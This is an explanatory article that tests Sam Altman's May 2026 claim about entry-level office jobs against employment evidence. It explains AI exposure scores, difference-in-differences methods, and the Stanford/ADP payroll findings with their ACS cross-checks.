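# Has AI eliminated entry-level office jobs? Sam Altman's May 2026 statement and the employment data of 2025 and 2026

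## What Altman said, and what would test it

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and company executives have argued over whether artificial intelligence is taking office work away from people at the start of their careers. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write, summarise and produce computer code. Junior analysts, paralegals and programmers spend much of their day on these tasks. "Entry-level white-collar jobs" usually means office jobs like theirs, which people can get with little or no experience and in which they learn enough to move up. If employers stop filling these jobs, new graduates will be the first affected, and some years later employers may have nobody to promote.

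On 26 May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. He gave no figures. Plenty of employment data is relevant, but how it bears on his statement depends on exactly what he was claiming.

### The interview in Sydney

Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, interviewed Altman by video at a conference the bank held in Sydney. The fullest account is a Reuters report, which Claims Journal reprinted as *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). Altman told Comyn he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now" than had occurred, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". He said he now understood better why it had not happened, and called it "an area where my intuitions were just off".

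He did not withdraw the warning. He said some critics tell him he could have spared the world a lot of fear. He answered that he had seen a real risk and thought people should talk about it, "and it still may". The sentence breaks off there, but he evidently meant that the losses may still come. He did rule out the sort of "jobs apocalypse" that he said some other AI companies talk about. Reuters noted that he cited no jobs numbers and that a growing list of companies, including the host bank, had announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs.

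He attributed the missing losses to a "human part" of employment that AI cannot replace. He had let an AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, with a note that the reply came from "Sam's AI". Then he went back to answering some of them himself, because people care about dealing with people. This is weak evidence about entry-level jobs. People value a chief executive's message because of who sent it, but few care who compiled the first version of a spreadsheet, and junior office work probably involves more spreadsheets than personal correspondence. Altman also said that the experience had changed his mind "in both positive and negative ways". *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026), which Fortune published the same day, omits that qualification from its quotation.

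In Commonwealth Bank's own write-up, *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), Altman says of the economy's adoption of AI that "we're still very early", and that companies have yet to work out how to run more efficiently with it. He does not tie this to entry-level jobs, but it would explain their survival just as well as a preference for dealing with a person. If colleagues' and customers' preference for a person is what preserves junior jobs, the jobs may continue to survive as the software improves, but if the reason is that companies have barely begun to use the software, a low count of job losses in May 2026 tells us little about 2028.

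### Forecasts before the statement, and remarks after it

The best-known forecast in this debate came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May 2025, he said that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Altman spoke in Sydney almost exactly a year later, at the start of that forecast period, which runs until May 2030. Data up to mid-2026 therefore cannot refute the forecast outright, but US unemployment was still well below Amodei's range in June 2026, at 4.2 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

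Amodei's position has shifted. Lichtenberg recounts that in January 2026 Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people spend their time on the remaining 10% and produce far more. By June he again said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

Altman's earlier remarks are less clear. In early June 2025 he compared AI to "an intern that can work for a couple of hours", as Fore reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs* (2025). He also told Uncapped, his brother's podcast, that "a lot of jobs will go away", but added that people have always been good at finding new things to do. Rogelberg treats the Sydney interview as a reversal of Altman's June 2025 warnings.

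But that same June the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, asked Altman and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, whether they agreed with Amodei's figure of half. The answer was "No, I don't", which the financial news site Barchart attributes to Altman. Lightcap said that OpenAI had no evidence of companies replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Altman expected some whole categories of jobs to disappear, with "real pain", and faster than in earlier technological changes. But he expected entry-level workers to do best, because they were the most fluent with the new tools. One of the hosts wrote in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that the disagreement with Anthropic was about speed, and that the OpenAI executives thought technology spreads through society more slowly than Amodei was suggesting.

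Altman's later statements are just as mixed. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he acknowledged the predictions that AI would replace half of the entry-level white-collar workforce, and looked forward to "completely new" and very well-paid jobs. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that "current jobs are going to get disrupted". Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, interpreted this as Altman doubling down on Amodei's idea, though the words Angelo quotes include neither a scale nor a date. The closest Altman came to a number was a borrowed figure for the normal turnover of jobs, in which about half of all jobs change every 75 years. According to Euronews (2026), he had predicted that AI could compress that turnover. But a job can change without disappearing, and "compress" doesn't specify whether the turnover would take fifty years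 or five.

Altman said he had been wrong, but it isn't clear about what. He had rejected the most alarming figure in circulation a year earlier and had never given one of his own.

Altman's later statements were mixed. In July 2026 he predicted that people would be busier than they expect in a world with superintelligent AI (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*). In October, in an interview with Stanford's business school, he said that AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster than people do them now, and would entirely take over "wide swaths" of today's jobs, though more slowly than many expect. He also told students that a time of great change is the time to start a career, since driven people with fresh skills often come out ahead "when the ground is shaking the most" (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic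 disappointment' in Gen Z*). He was talking mostly about founding companies, to an audience at one of the world's most selective business schools, so his remark is not a forecast for ordinary graduates seeking junior office jobs.

Altman also had a financial interest in how his statement was received. When he spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to file for a US share offering that might value it at $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. The company filed confidentially in June, AP (2026) reported. By September the offering had slipped to 2027, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). The planned offering might be a reason to discount his statement, but it is hard to know in which direction. A company about to seek public investors gains from calming voters and politicians, but it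 also gains from persuading investors that its product can do expensive human work. The second incentive is stronger if most of its revenue comes from business customers, as OpenAI's president told a conference in November, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). Altman's motive therefore can't settle whether he was right, and the statement has to be tested against the employment data.

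### Three readings of one sentence

Taken literally, Altman said that job losses had fallen short of his expectation. Testing that requires the number he expected, which he never published. Suppose AI had eliminated 100,000 entry-level office jobs by May 2026. The statement would be true if he had expected a million and false if he had expected 50,000. Employment statistics can't settle the matter without a dated forecast from Altman that gives a quantity and a deadline. Read this way, the statement describes his state of mind, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve it.

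Most listeners probably heard a bigger claim, that AI has eliminated few entry-level office jobs. Data can test this claim. The test requires knowing how many people held such jobs before ChatGPT, how many held them in the spring of 2026, and how much of any fall was due to AI. It also requires a definition of "few". A loss of 100,000 jobs is small compared with the US workforce of more than 160 million, but large compared with the number of graduates who look for a first office job in a given year. Altman also named no country, but most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States.

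A third reading is that AI has had little effect on entry-level work. This doesn't follow from "few jobs eliminated", though people easily assume it does. AI might have a large effect by causing employers to hire far fewer juniors, while the total number of jobs holds steady because fewer people quit. The third reading could also be true even if many jobs have gone, for example because high interest rates made companies cautious. Judging AI's effect requires comparing work that AI can do with work that it can't, before and after the technology arrived, and ruling out other causes as far as possible. The comparison should cover pay and the content of jobs too, since a job can remain after AI has taken over the tasks that used to train the person in it.

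The choice of outcome also matters. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that, compared with workers in less exposed jobs, unemployment had not worsened among those whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to automate. In the same essay, Lichtenberg reports, he noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened, consistent with earlier findings from Stanford. Both can be true because a graduate who fails to find a job as an analyst and takes one in a café counts as employed, so does not raise the unemployment rate.

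The phrase "by now" refers to May 2026, but a study published that month typically uses employment data that end months earlier. Figures for the summer and autumn of 2026 can show whether Altman's statement has held up, but not whether he had good grounds for it when he made it.

### How researchers score exposure

Governments publish no statistics on which jobs AI can do, so researchers give each occupation an AI exposure score, which measures the extent to which AI could do, or already does, the occupation's tasks. In the United States, they usually base the scores on O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks of each occupation.

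One approach is to rate tasks, as Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors did in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model each rated whether access to a large language model would cut the time a task needs by at least half without lowering the quality. A task counts as directly exposed if the model alone would save that much time. It counts as exposed with extra software if someone would first have to build a program around the model, such as one that lets it search a company's files. All other tasks count as unexposed. A commonly used version of the score gives full weight to directly exposed tasks and half weight to those that need extra software.

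The other approach is to look at how people use AI. Anthropic matches samples of conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET and records which tasks appear. It also separates automation, where the user hands the task to the model, from augmentation, where the user works through it with the model.

Suppose a paralegal's job has ten equally important tasks (the ratings here are invented). A language model alone could halve the time for three of them: drafting routine letters, summarising witness statements and proofreading. With extra software, it could do the same for four more: searching case law, sorting electronic evidence, filling in court forms and tracking deadlines. It couldn't help with the other three: sitting with a nervous client, delivering papers by hand and assisting in the courtroom. The score is then (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5. Now suppose that Claude conversations cover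 four of the ten tasks, and that users hand over two of those four completely. A score based on all use would be 0.4, and one based on automation alone would be 0.2.

An occupation's rank matters more than its score. Researchers typically rank all occupations from least to most exposed and divide them into five groups, called exposure quintiles, with the fifth being the most exposed. The paralegal could fall in the fifth quintile on one measure and the fourth on another, so a study's result can depend on which measure it uses.

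Task ratings are guesses about what AI could do, and the ratings from 2023 are guesses about models much weaker than those of 2026. They also don't measure whether anyone uses AI for those tasks. Usage scores measure actual use, but only among one company's customers. They also don't identify who is asking, so the classifier may count a student's request for help with a tenancy dispute as paralegal work.

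Neither kind of score predicts job losses. Exposure means that AI can save time on a task, which can lead an employer to hire fewer people, or to lower prices, sell more and hire more people. Altman made the second argument about programmers on Hard Fork, saying that companies that had expected to need fewer of them were finding they wanted more. The scores only identify which occupations to check for shrinking employment.

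### Why age stands in for "entry-level"

An exposure score applies to a whole occupation, so a programmer in the first week of a first job has the same score as one with twenty years of experience. Payroll files and government surveys mostly record a worker's occupation and age but not their seniority. Most studies therefore treat early-career workers, meaning people in their early twenties and usually aged 22 to 25, as the holders of entry-level jobs.

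Age is a reasonable stand-in for entry-level status, because most young office workers have not been in their jobs long, but it misclassifies some people. A 25-year-old who started at 21 may already be training others. Many first-year lawyers, a common example in articles about AI and junior jobs, are over 25 because of law school and so fall outside the group. A 40-year-old who retrains as a programmer holds an entry-level job but isn't counted. The size of the group also changes for reasons unrelated to employers, such as birth rates two decades earlier or more graduates staying on for a master's degree when jobs look scarce.

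"Exposed" and "white-collar" do not cover the same jobs either. White-collar is a loose label for office, professional and clerical work. Amodei's version in Axios covered technology, finance, law and consulting. A call-centre agent who handles refunds by chat does highly exposed work, but few people would think of that agent when they hear about threatened white-collar careers. A young construction manager has a salaried professional job but spends much of the day on a building site, where a language model saves little time. A study of the most exposed quintile therefore includes some workers Altman probably didn't mean and omits some he did.

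### How a job disappears without a dismissal

Companies may more often eliminate jobs without laying anyone off, although the word "eliminated" suggests layoffs. In the scenario that Axios laid out alongside Amodei's forecast, companies first stop opening new jobs, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only after that replace existing workers.

The change in employment is hires minus separations, which include people who quit, retire or lose their jobs. For example, a firm with 100 junior analysts might lose 30 in an ordinary year and hire 30 to replace them, which keeps the total at 100.

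| What the firm does | Hires | Separations | Analysts at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Dismisses 10 analysts | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Leaves 10 vacancies unfilled | 20 | 30 | 90 |

Ten jobs are lost in both of the lower rows, but layoff counts include only those lost through dismissal. The ten people dismissed can say what happened to them, and the press may report it. Unfilled vacancies leave no such record. The ten graduates who would have been hired are working elsewhere, studying or still applying, and none of them knows they would have got one of the jobs.

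It is also the kind that affects young workers most. Everyone aged 22 to 25 ages out of that group within four years, so the number of them in an occupation depends almost entirely on how many newcomers employers hire. A hiring freeze that barely reduces the total workforce can quickly leave an occupation with few workers this young. Early-career employment is therefore a sensitive measure of hiring, and it can fall sharply even when very few people of any age lose a job they already had.

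### Relative and absolute decline

Many headline figures in this field are relative declines, which measure how far one group's employment fell compared with another group's. These figures are easy to misread, so the table shows three imaginary economies that each start with 1,000 early-career workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in less exposed ones.

| | Exposed, at the end | Less exposed, at the end | Change in exposed jobs | Change relative to less exposed | Kept-pace gap |
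|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 1,080 | 1,200 | +8% | −10% | 120 jobs |
| Slow growth | 990 | 1,100 | −1% | −10% | 110 jobs |
| Stagnation | 900 | 1,000 | −10% | −10% | 100 jobs |

A researcher would report a relative decline of 10 percent in all three cases, because exposed employment ends at nine tenths of less exposed employment each time. But the exposed occupations gained 80 jobs in the boom and lost 100 in the stagnant economy. Reading "a 10 percent decline" as "one job in ten is gone" would be correct only for the last row.

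The kept-pace gap in the final column expresses the relative figure as a number of jobs. It is how many more jobs there would be in exposed occupations if employment there had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. In the boom, there would have been 1,200 jobs, 120 more than there were. Whether AI "eliminated" those 120 jobs depends partly on whether the word covers jobs that never existed. It also depends on whether AI caused the gap, since the less exposed occupations might have grown faster even without it.

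### Comparing groups over time

The usual way to get at cause is a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change over time in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

With the boom figures, that is 8 − 20 = −12 percentage points. Researchers often subtract logarithms of employment instead, which compares the groups by ratio and gives the same 10 percent relative decline in all three rows. The subtraction removes whatever affects both groups alike, such as a recession that slows all hiring equally. The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI.

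Data from the years before the event can partly test that assumption. If the groups were already diverging, there is a pre-trend. Suppose employment in exposed occupations grew one percentage point a year more slowly than in other occupations from 2018 until ChatGPT's release, and three points a year more slowly afterward. In the three years after the release, the gap would widen by nine points. Three of those points would be expected if the earlier trend had continued, leaving six that could be due to AI or to anything else that changed at the same time. The absence of a pre-trend supports the assumption, but it doesn't rule out a second shock that hits the same occupations in the same months.

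The comparison group can also distort the estimate. Suppose that the exposed and less exposed groups each start with 1,000 young workers, and 50 people who cannot get exposed jobs take less exposed ones. The groups end at 950 and 1,050. The relative decline is about 9.5 percent and the kept-pace gap is 100 jobs, although only 50 people moved and total employment is unchanged. The method counts each of them twice, once as a loss to the exposed group and once as a gain to the comparison group. Some researchers instead compare young workers with older ones in the same occupations. This accounts for a slump that hits a whole occupation, but it has the same problem if AI leads employers to want more experienced staff.

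Finally, a study may produce a null result, which is an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weaker than a finding of no effect. For example, an estimated decline of 2 percent with a margin of error of 5 percentage points is a null result, but in a group of one million workers it is consistent with anything from a loss of 70,000 jobs to a gain of 30,000.

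## Payroll records from ADP

The Stanford findings that Peter McCrory mentioned in July 2026 come from payroll records. A payroll file lists everyone a firm paid in a given month, so researchers with enough of these files can count young programmers or bookkeepers month by month without relying on a survey. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University got access to such files from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, and released their first results in August 2025. The newest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), appeared in August 2026 with data through June. The title compares early-career workers to the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

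### The sample and the scores

ADP handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million US employees, or roughly one American worker in six according to Fortune (2026). The researchers use only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because a firm that switched to another payroll company would otherwise look as if it had fired everyone. They count full-time workers under 70 at those firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. A second, smaller panel goes back to January 2018 and covers more of the period before ChatGPT.

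The main advantage of this sample is its size. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records for between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in each month. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate, includes between 23 and 48 software developers of that age. With so few people, a handful of chance differences can look like a boom or a collapse in employment.

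Payroll files contain job titles but no AI exposure scores. ADP's research team assigns more than 7,000 standardised titles to the government's occupation codes, and the Stanford researchers use those codes to give each worker a score. Their main score uses GPT-4's version of the Eloundou task ratings, with half weight for tasks that need extra software. They divide the occupations into quintiles by score. The most exposed quintile includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers, and the fourth includes sales managers and supervisors of office staff. The lower three include cleaners, warehouse workers, nursing assistants, lorry drivers and registered nurses. The study therefore largely compares desk work with manual work and care.

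Errors in the job titles carry over into the results. Among men of all ages in the sample, the largest occupation in the top quintile is "chief executives", ahead of customer service representatives, so ADP's system has probably put some less senior managers under that label. About 30 percent of workers have no title. In the August 2026 revision, the researchers filled these gaps where they could, using the same worker's title from an earlier or later month. They describe the findings as largely insensitive to this choice. The pattern appears either way, but by June 2026 early-career employment in the top quintile had fallen 12 percent with the gaps filled and 8 percent without.

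### How the 19 percent arises

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude from this that there is no sign of widespread job displacement, the first of their six findings. That fits Altman's remark, but early-career workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment would barely affect the total.

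The second finding concerns those workers. Employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure comes from dividing one by the other:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Early-career employment in exposed occupations was thus 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This percentage is the kept-pace gap. In the same data, the two growth rates differ by 21 percentage points.

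Total employment at these ages fell by only 1.9 percent. An example of 1,000 early-career workers in November 2022 shows how that fits with a 19 percent gap. About 570 of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles. That is more than two fifths because each quintile contains the same number of occupations, and exposed occupations tend to employ more people. In the sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public website that tracks the same trends, the most exposed quintile contains 38 percent of workers of all ages and the least exposed contains 6 percent.

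| Early-career workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 570 | 507 | −63 | 627 |
| Other three quintiles | 430 | 473 | +43 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | −20 | 1,100 |

A newspaper could accurately report any of three different losses from this table. Total early-career employment fell by 20, employment in exposed occupations fell by 63, and the kept-pace gap is 120, which is 19 percent of 627.

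The figure of 120 assumes that employment in exposed occupations would have grown by 10 percent if nothing had held it back. The figure is too high if some of the 43 extra people in less exposed jobs took them because they couldn't find exposed ones. If all 43 did, less exposed employment would not have grown at all otherwise, and the shortfall would be 63. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether workers had begun to move between quintiles more often and found little change. But this check would miss a graduate who becomes a nursing assistant after failing to find a first job in accounting, because that graduate has never held an exposed job.

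Young workers also fell behind older ones by more than the 2 percent drop in their own employment, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent among workers aged 35 to 40.

### Older workers in the same occupations

The researchers also used a regression across 608 occupations to estimate the gap between each quintile and the least exposed one, using the panel of firms that goes back to 2018. Early-career employment in the top quintile fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the bottom quintile, with a margin of error of about 7 points. In the fourth quintile, the relative fall was about 14 points. The second and third quintiles were statistically indistinguishable from the bottom one.

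Early-career employment therefore drops between the third and fourth quintiles of AI exposure, rather than declining steadily as exposure rises. The occupations also change at roughly that point, from nursing and driving to office work. The drop is consistent with AI threatening jobs only above some level of exposure, but also with some other problem affecting young office workers.

The results for older workers make a general slump in exposed occupations an unlikely explanation, because a slump in demand for accountants, for example, should have hurt 45-year-old accountants too. In the same regression, the relative decline in the top quintile was 5 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and 1 point for those aged 31 to 34. Estimates for the older groups were between −1 and +3 points. None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The panel of firms that starts in 2021 shows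 a statistically significant decline of 7 points for the 26 to 30 group, so the gap may extend somewhat beyond age 25, but there is no sign of it past 35. These results can't exclude causes that affect only newcomers, such as firms becoming wary of hiring anyone.

Individual occupations follow the same pattern. In the November 2025 version, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak by September 2025, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. Among health aides, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones. But there are many exceptions. Early-career employment rose in about 30 percent of the occupations in the top quintile and did not rise in about 40 percent of those in the bottom quintile.

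### Fewer hires

Payroll records can show whether employment fell because firms hired fewer people or because more people left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they weren't the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears. They add up the hires and the separations separately over twelve months, then divide each total by the number of workers employed at the start of that period.

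Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among early-career workers, separation rates fell at least as much in the top exposure quintile as in the bottom one, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. A gap in hiring between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022. Firms in the sample reduced their junior office staff mostly by leaving vacancies unfilled.

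The separation rate could be low even if layoffs rose, as long as quitting fell by more. Falling separations explain part of the fall in hiring, because a firm that loses fewer people has fewer posts to refill. They can't explain all of it, because early-career employment in exposed occupations fell, so firms must have hired too few young workers to replace those who left or turned 26.

These records give little reason to doubt Altman's statement if "eliminated" means that someone lost a job. But if the word also covers jobs that employers stopped filling, 63 of every 570 exposed early-career jobs in the sample had been eliminated by June 2026, whatever the cause.

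### Automating and complementary uses of AI

The researchers then replaced the task ratings with Anthropic's measures of automation and augmentation, which are based on Claude conversations. Early-career employment fell in occupations where users most often hand over whole tasks (automation), but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with the model (augmentation).

Occupations with a lot of automation often have a lot of complementary use too, so the researchers put automation, complementary use and overall use into a single regression. They measured each in standard deviations, one of which is roughly the distance from an average occupation to one in the top sixth. The change in early-career employment was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. The other two measures had no statistically significant relationship with early-career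 employment. The difference associated with automation was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Complementary use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Newer Claude data, from September 2025 to April 2026, give much the same result for automation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this contrast as their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the decline. It is suggestive because few other explanations predict it. For example, there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt occupations more when people use AI to automate tasks than when they use it as a collaborator. But the earliest Claude data date from 2025, more than two years into the decline, and causation could run the other way if firms with fewer juniors hand more work to AI. Another limitation is that Claude itself sorts the conversations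 into automation and collaboration.

Early-career employment in the top quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labour force, and fell least in the states with the least use. It fell by about 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South. These differences hint at an effect of AI, but places that adopt AI early differ in many other ways, including how many technology companies they have.

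The researchers suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge found in textbooks and manuals more easily than the tacit knowledge people gain through practice. Recent graduates have much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. The researchers had an OpenAI model rate each of ADP's 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for its reliance on each type. Early-career employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Colleges teach mostly codified knowledge, and the early-career result is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

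### Pay

The sixth finding is that base pay has changed little. After adjusting for inflation, the researchers found hardly any difference in pay trends between exposed and less exposed occupations at any age, even though a drop in demand for junior office workers could also have lowered their pay.

Average pay could conceal a cut in starting salaries, because when a firm stops hiring, its remaining young staff are on average more experienced and better paid. The researchers therefore looked at new hires separately and found no clear relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young workers. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay rose somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was also true of older workers, and the differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

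One possible reason is that employers are reluctant to cut pay, at least in the short run, and adjust the number of people they employ instead. Another is that AI pushes pay in both directions, lowering it where it takes over expert tasks and raising it where it takes over routine ones. The records don't show which explanation is right. Base pay also excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so an employer could have cut total pay without changing these figures.

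### Three headline figures and two methods

The headline figure has changed with each major version.

| Version | Data end | Headline | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed quintiles, within firms |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most and least exposed quintiles, within firms |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed quintiles and the other three, all firms together |

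The headline figure rises by three points each time, but the third figure comes from a different method than the first two, so they aren't directly comparable. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the newest method to data ending in July 2025, they got 15 percent. The same method gives 19 percent for June 2026, so the gap widened by four points in eleven months. They base their third finding, that the gap has continued to grow, on this comparison.

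The older method was meant to remove the effect of trouble at particular firms. Suppose a bank loses business and halves its hiring of young people for every kind of job. Banks employ many analysts and few warehouse workers, so a simple count across all firms would show this as a loss of exposed jobs. To avoid this, the researchers compared young workers in exposed jobs with those in the least exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month.

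The November headline's figure of 16 percent slightly overstated the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated. Their text gives it as 15 log points, or about 14 percent. Log points are a logarithmic unit close to a percentage when changes are small. The least exposed group had outgrown the most exposed one by 16 percent.

A bigger problem emerged in August 2026, when the researchers reran the August 2025 regression on new data. They had improved the matching of job codes to exposure scores and begun to fill in missing titles. With the same rules about which firms to include, the relative decline in the top quintile shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The fourth quintile still showed a decline, of 12.8 log points compared with 10.5 before. Looser rules, which admit more and smaller firms, give statistically significant declines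 of 6.8 log points in the top quintile and 11.3 in the fourth.

The method behind the first two headlines now gives less than half the original decline for the most exposed occupations, although the simple gap has grown. This weakens the argument that AI caused the gap. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the effect within firms to be largest in the most exposed quintile, but it is now larger in the fourth. The authors disclose this in the paper and acknowledge the sensitivity in their public summary. They say they now emphasise the simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices. The division itself requires none, but the resulting 19 percent does not account for trouble at particular firms.

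The November 2025 version was current when Altman spoke on 26 May 2026, and its data ended eight months before he spoke. It put the relative decline at 16 percent. It also found that early-career employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6 percent since late 2022, while older workers' employment in them had risen by 6 to 9 percent. In February 2026 the same researchers had published an update on timing. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 with their broadest set of controls, and the earlier losses probably had causes other than AI. The 19 percent figure and the weaker estimates within firms became public only in August.

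### The monthly dashboard

In June 2026 the lab and ADP Research, the payroll company's economics arm, launched the dashboard to update the study monthly (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Brynjolfsson told Fortune that month, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

The readings since then support him, though the monthly changes are small. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in all occupations was down 1.3 percent. The month before, she had reported a 0.2 percent fall in highly exposed occupations and a 0.6 percent rise in the least exposed. The change from −0.2 to +0.1 is too small to indicate a recovery.

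According to the dashboard page, last updated on 21 October 2026, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year for women and 2.5 percent a year for men since November 2022. Over the past year it shrank by 5.4 percent for women and 3.1 percent for men, so the decline hasn't slowed. But in the least exposed quintile, early-career women's employment also fell over the past year, by 3.6 percent, while men's rose by 1.1 percent. The latest annual fall for women was therefore only 1.8 percentage points larger in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The lab attributes most of the difference between the sexes to the jobs they hold. About 44 percent of early-career women in the sample work in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32 percent of men.

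The dashboard's sample also changes slightly each month, because the researchers select firms with five years of records up to that point. At launch it contained 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. The lab cautions that the sample is not representative of the US labour market or of ADP's full list of clients.

### How far the sample represents the country

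The sample of ADP clients overrepresents manufacturers and wholesalers, underrepresents shops and restaurants, and includes very few firms with under ten employees. Exposed jobs are also far more common in it than in the country as a whole. Among women aged 22 to 25, 66 percent work in the two most exposed quintiles in the ADP sample, compared with 41 percent in the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the US Census Bureau. For men of the same age, the figures are 51 and 34 percent.

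Keeping a fixed set of firms also biases the sample, because it includes only firms that survived. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the 3.1 percent growth in official payroll figures. Without the restriction, employment in the ADP records fell by 3.7 percent, largely because clients joined and left ADP. The researchers found a similar gap by AI exposure among young workers with and without the restriction, so the restriction doesn't create it. But the −11 and +10 percent figures describe surviving ADP clients, not national employment growth.

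Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the gap against the ACS, which then had data up to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, early-career employment in the top quintile fell by 13 percentage points relative to the bottom quintile in the ADP sample. In the ACS it fell by 2 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1. The ACS estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is precise enough to rule out a relative fall of 13 points. Limiting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match the ADP sample, hardly changes the estimate.

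Comparing the two sources by sector locates the disagreement.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, ACS | Gap in ADP, points | Gap in ACS, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
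| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly match. This sector includes banks, consultancies, law firms and software companies, and so most of what people mean by entry-level white-collar jobs. The ACS gap has a wide margin of error, from 7 to 35 points, mainly because few young people do low-exposure work in these industries. The ACS estimate for the sector's most exposed occupations is more precise. Early-career employment in them fell by 8 percent between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

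The ACS and ADP's records disagree most in education, health and public administration. In the ACS, early-career employment in this sector grew by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 12 percent in the least exposed. ADP's records show no similar pattern. Part of the difference may be a statistical artefact. For 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, and therefore how many people each respondent represents, and it advises avoiding comparisons of totals across years where possible. Counting respondents without weights reduces the sector's gap from 24.5 points to 11.2 and raises the national gap from about 2 points to between 4 and 5, still well short of 13.

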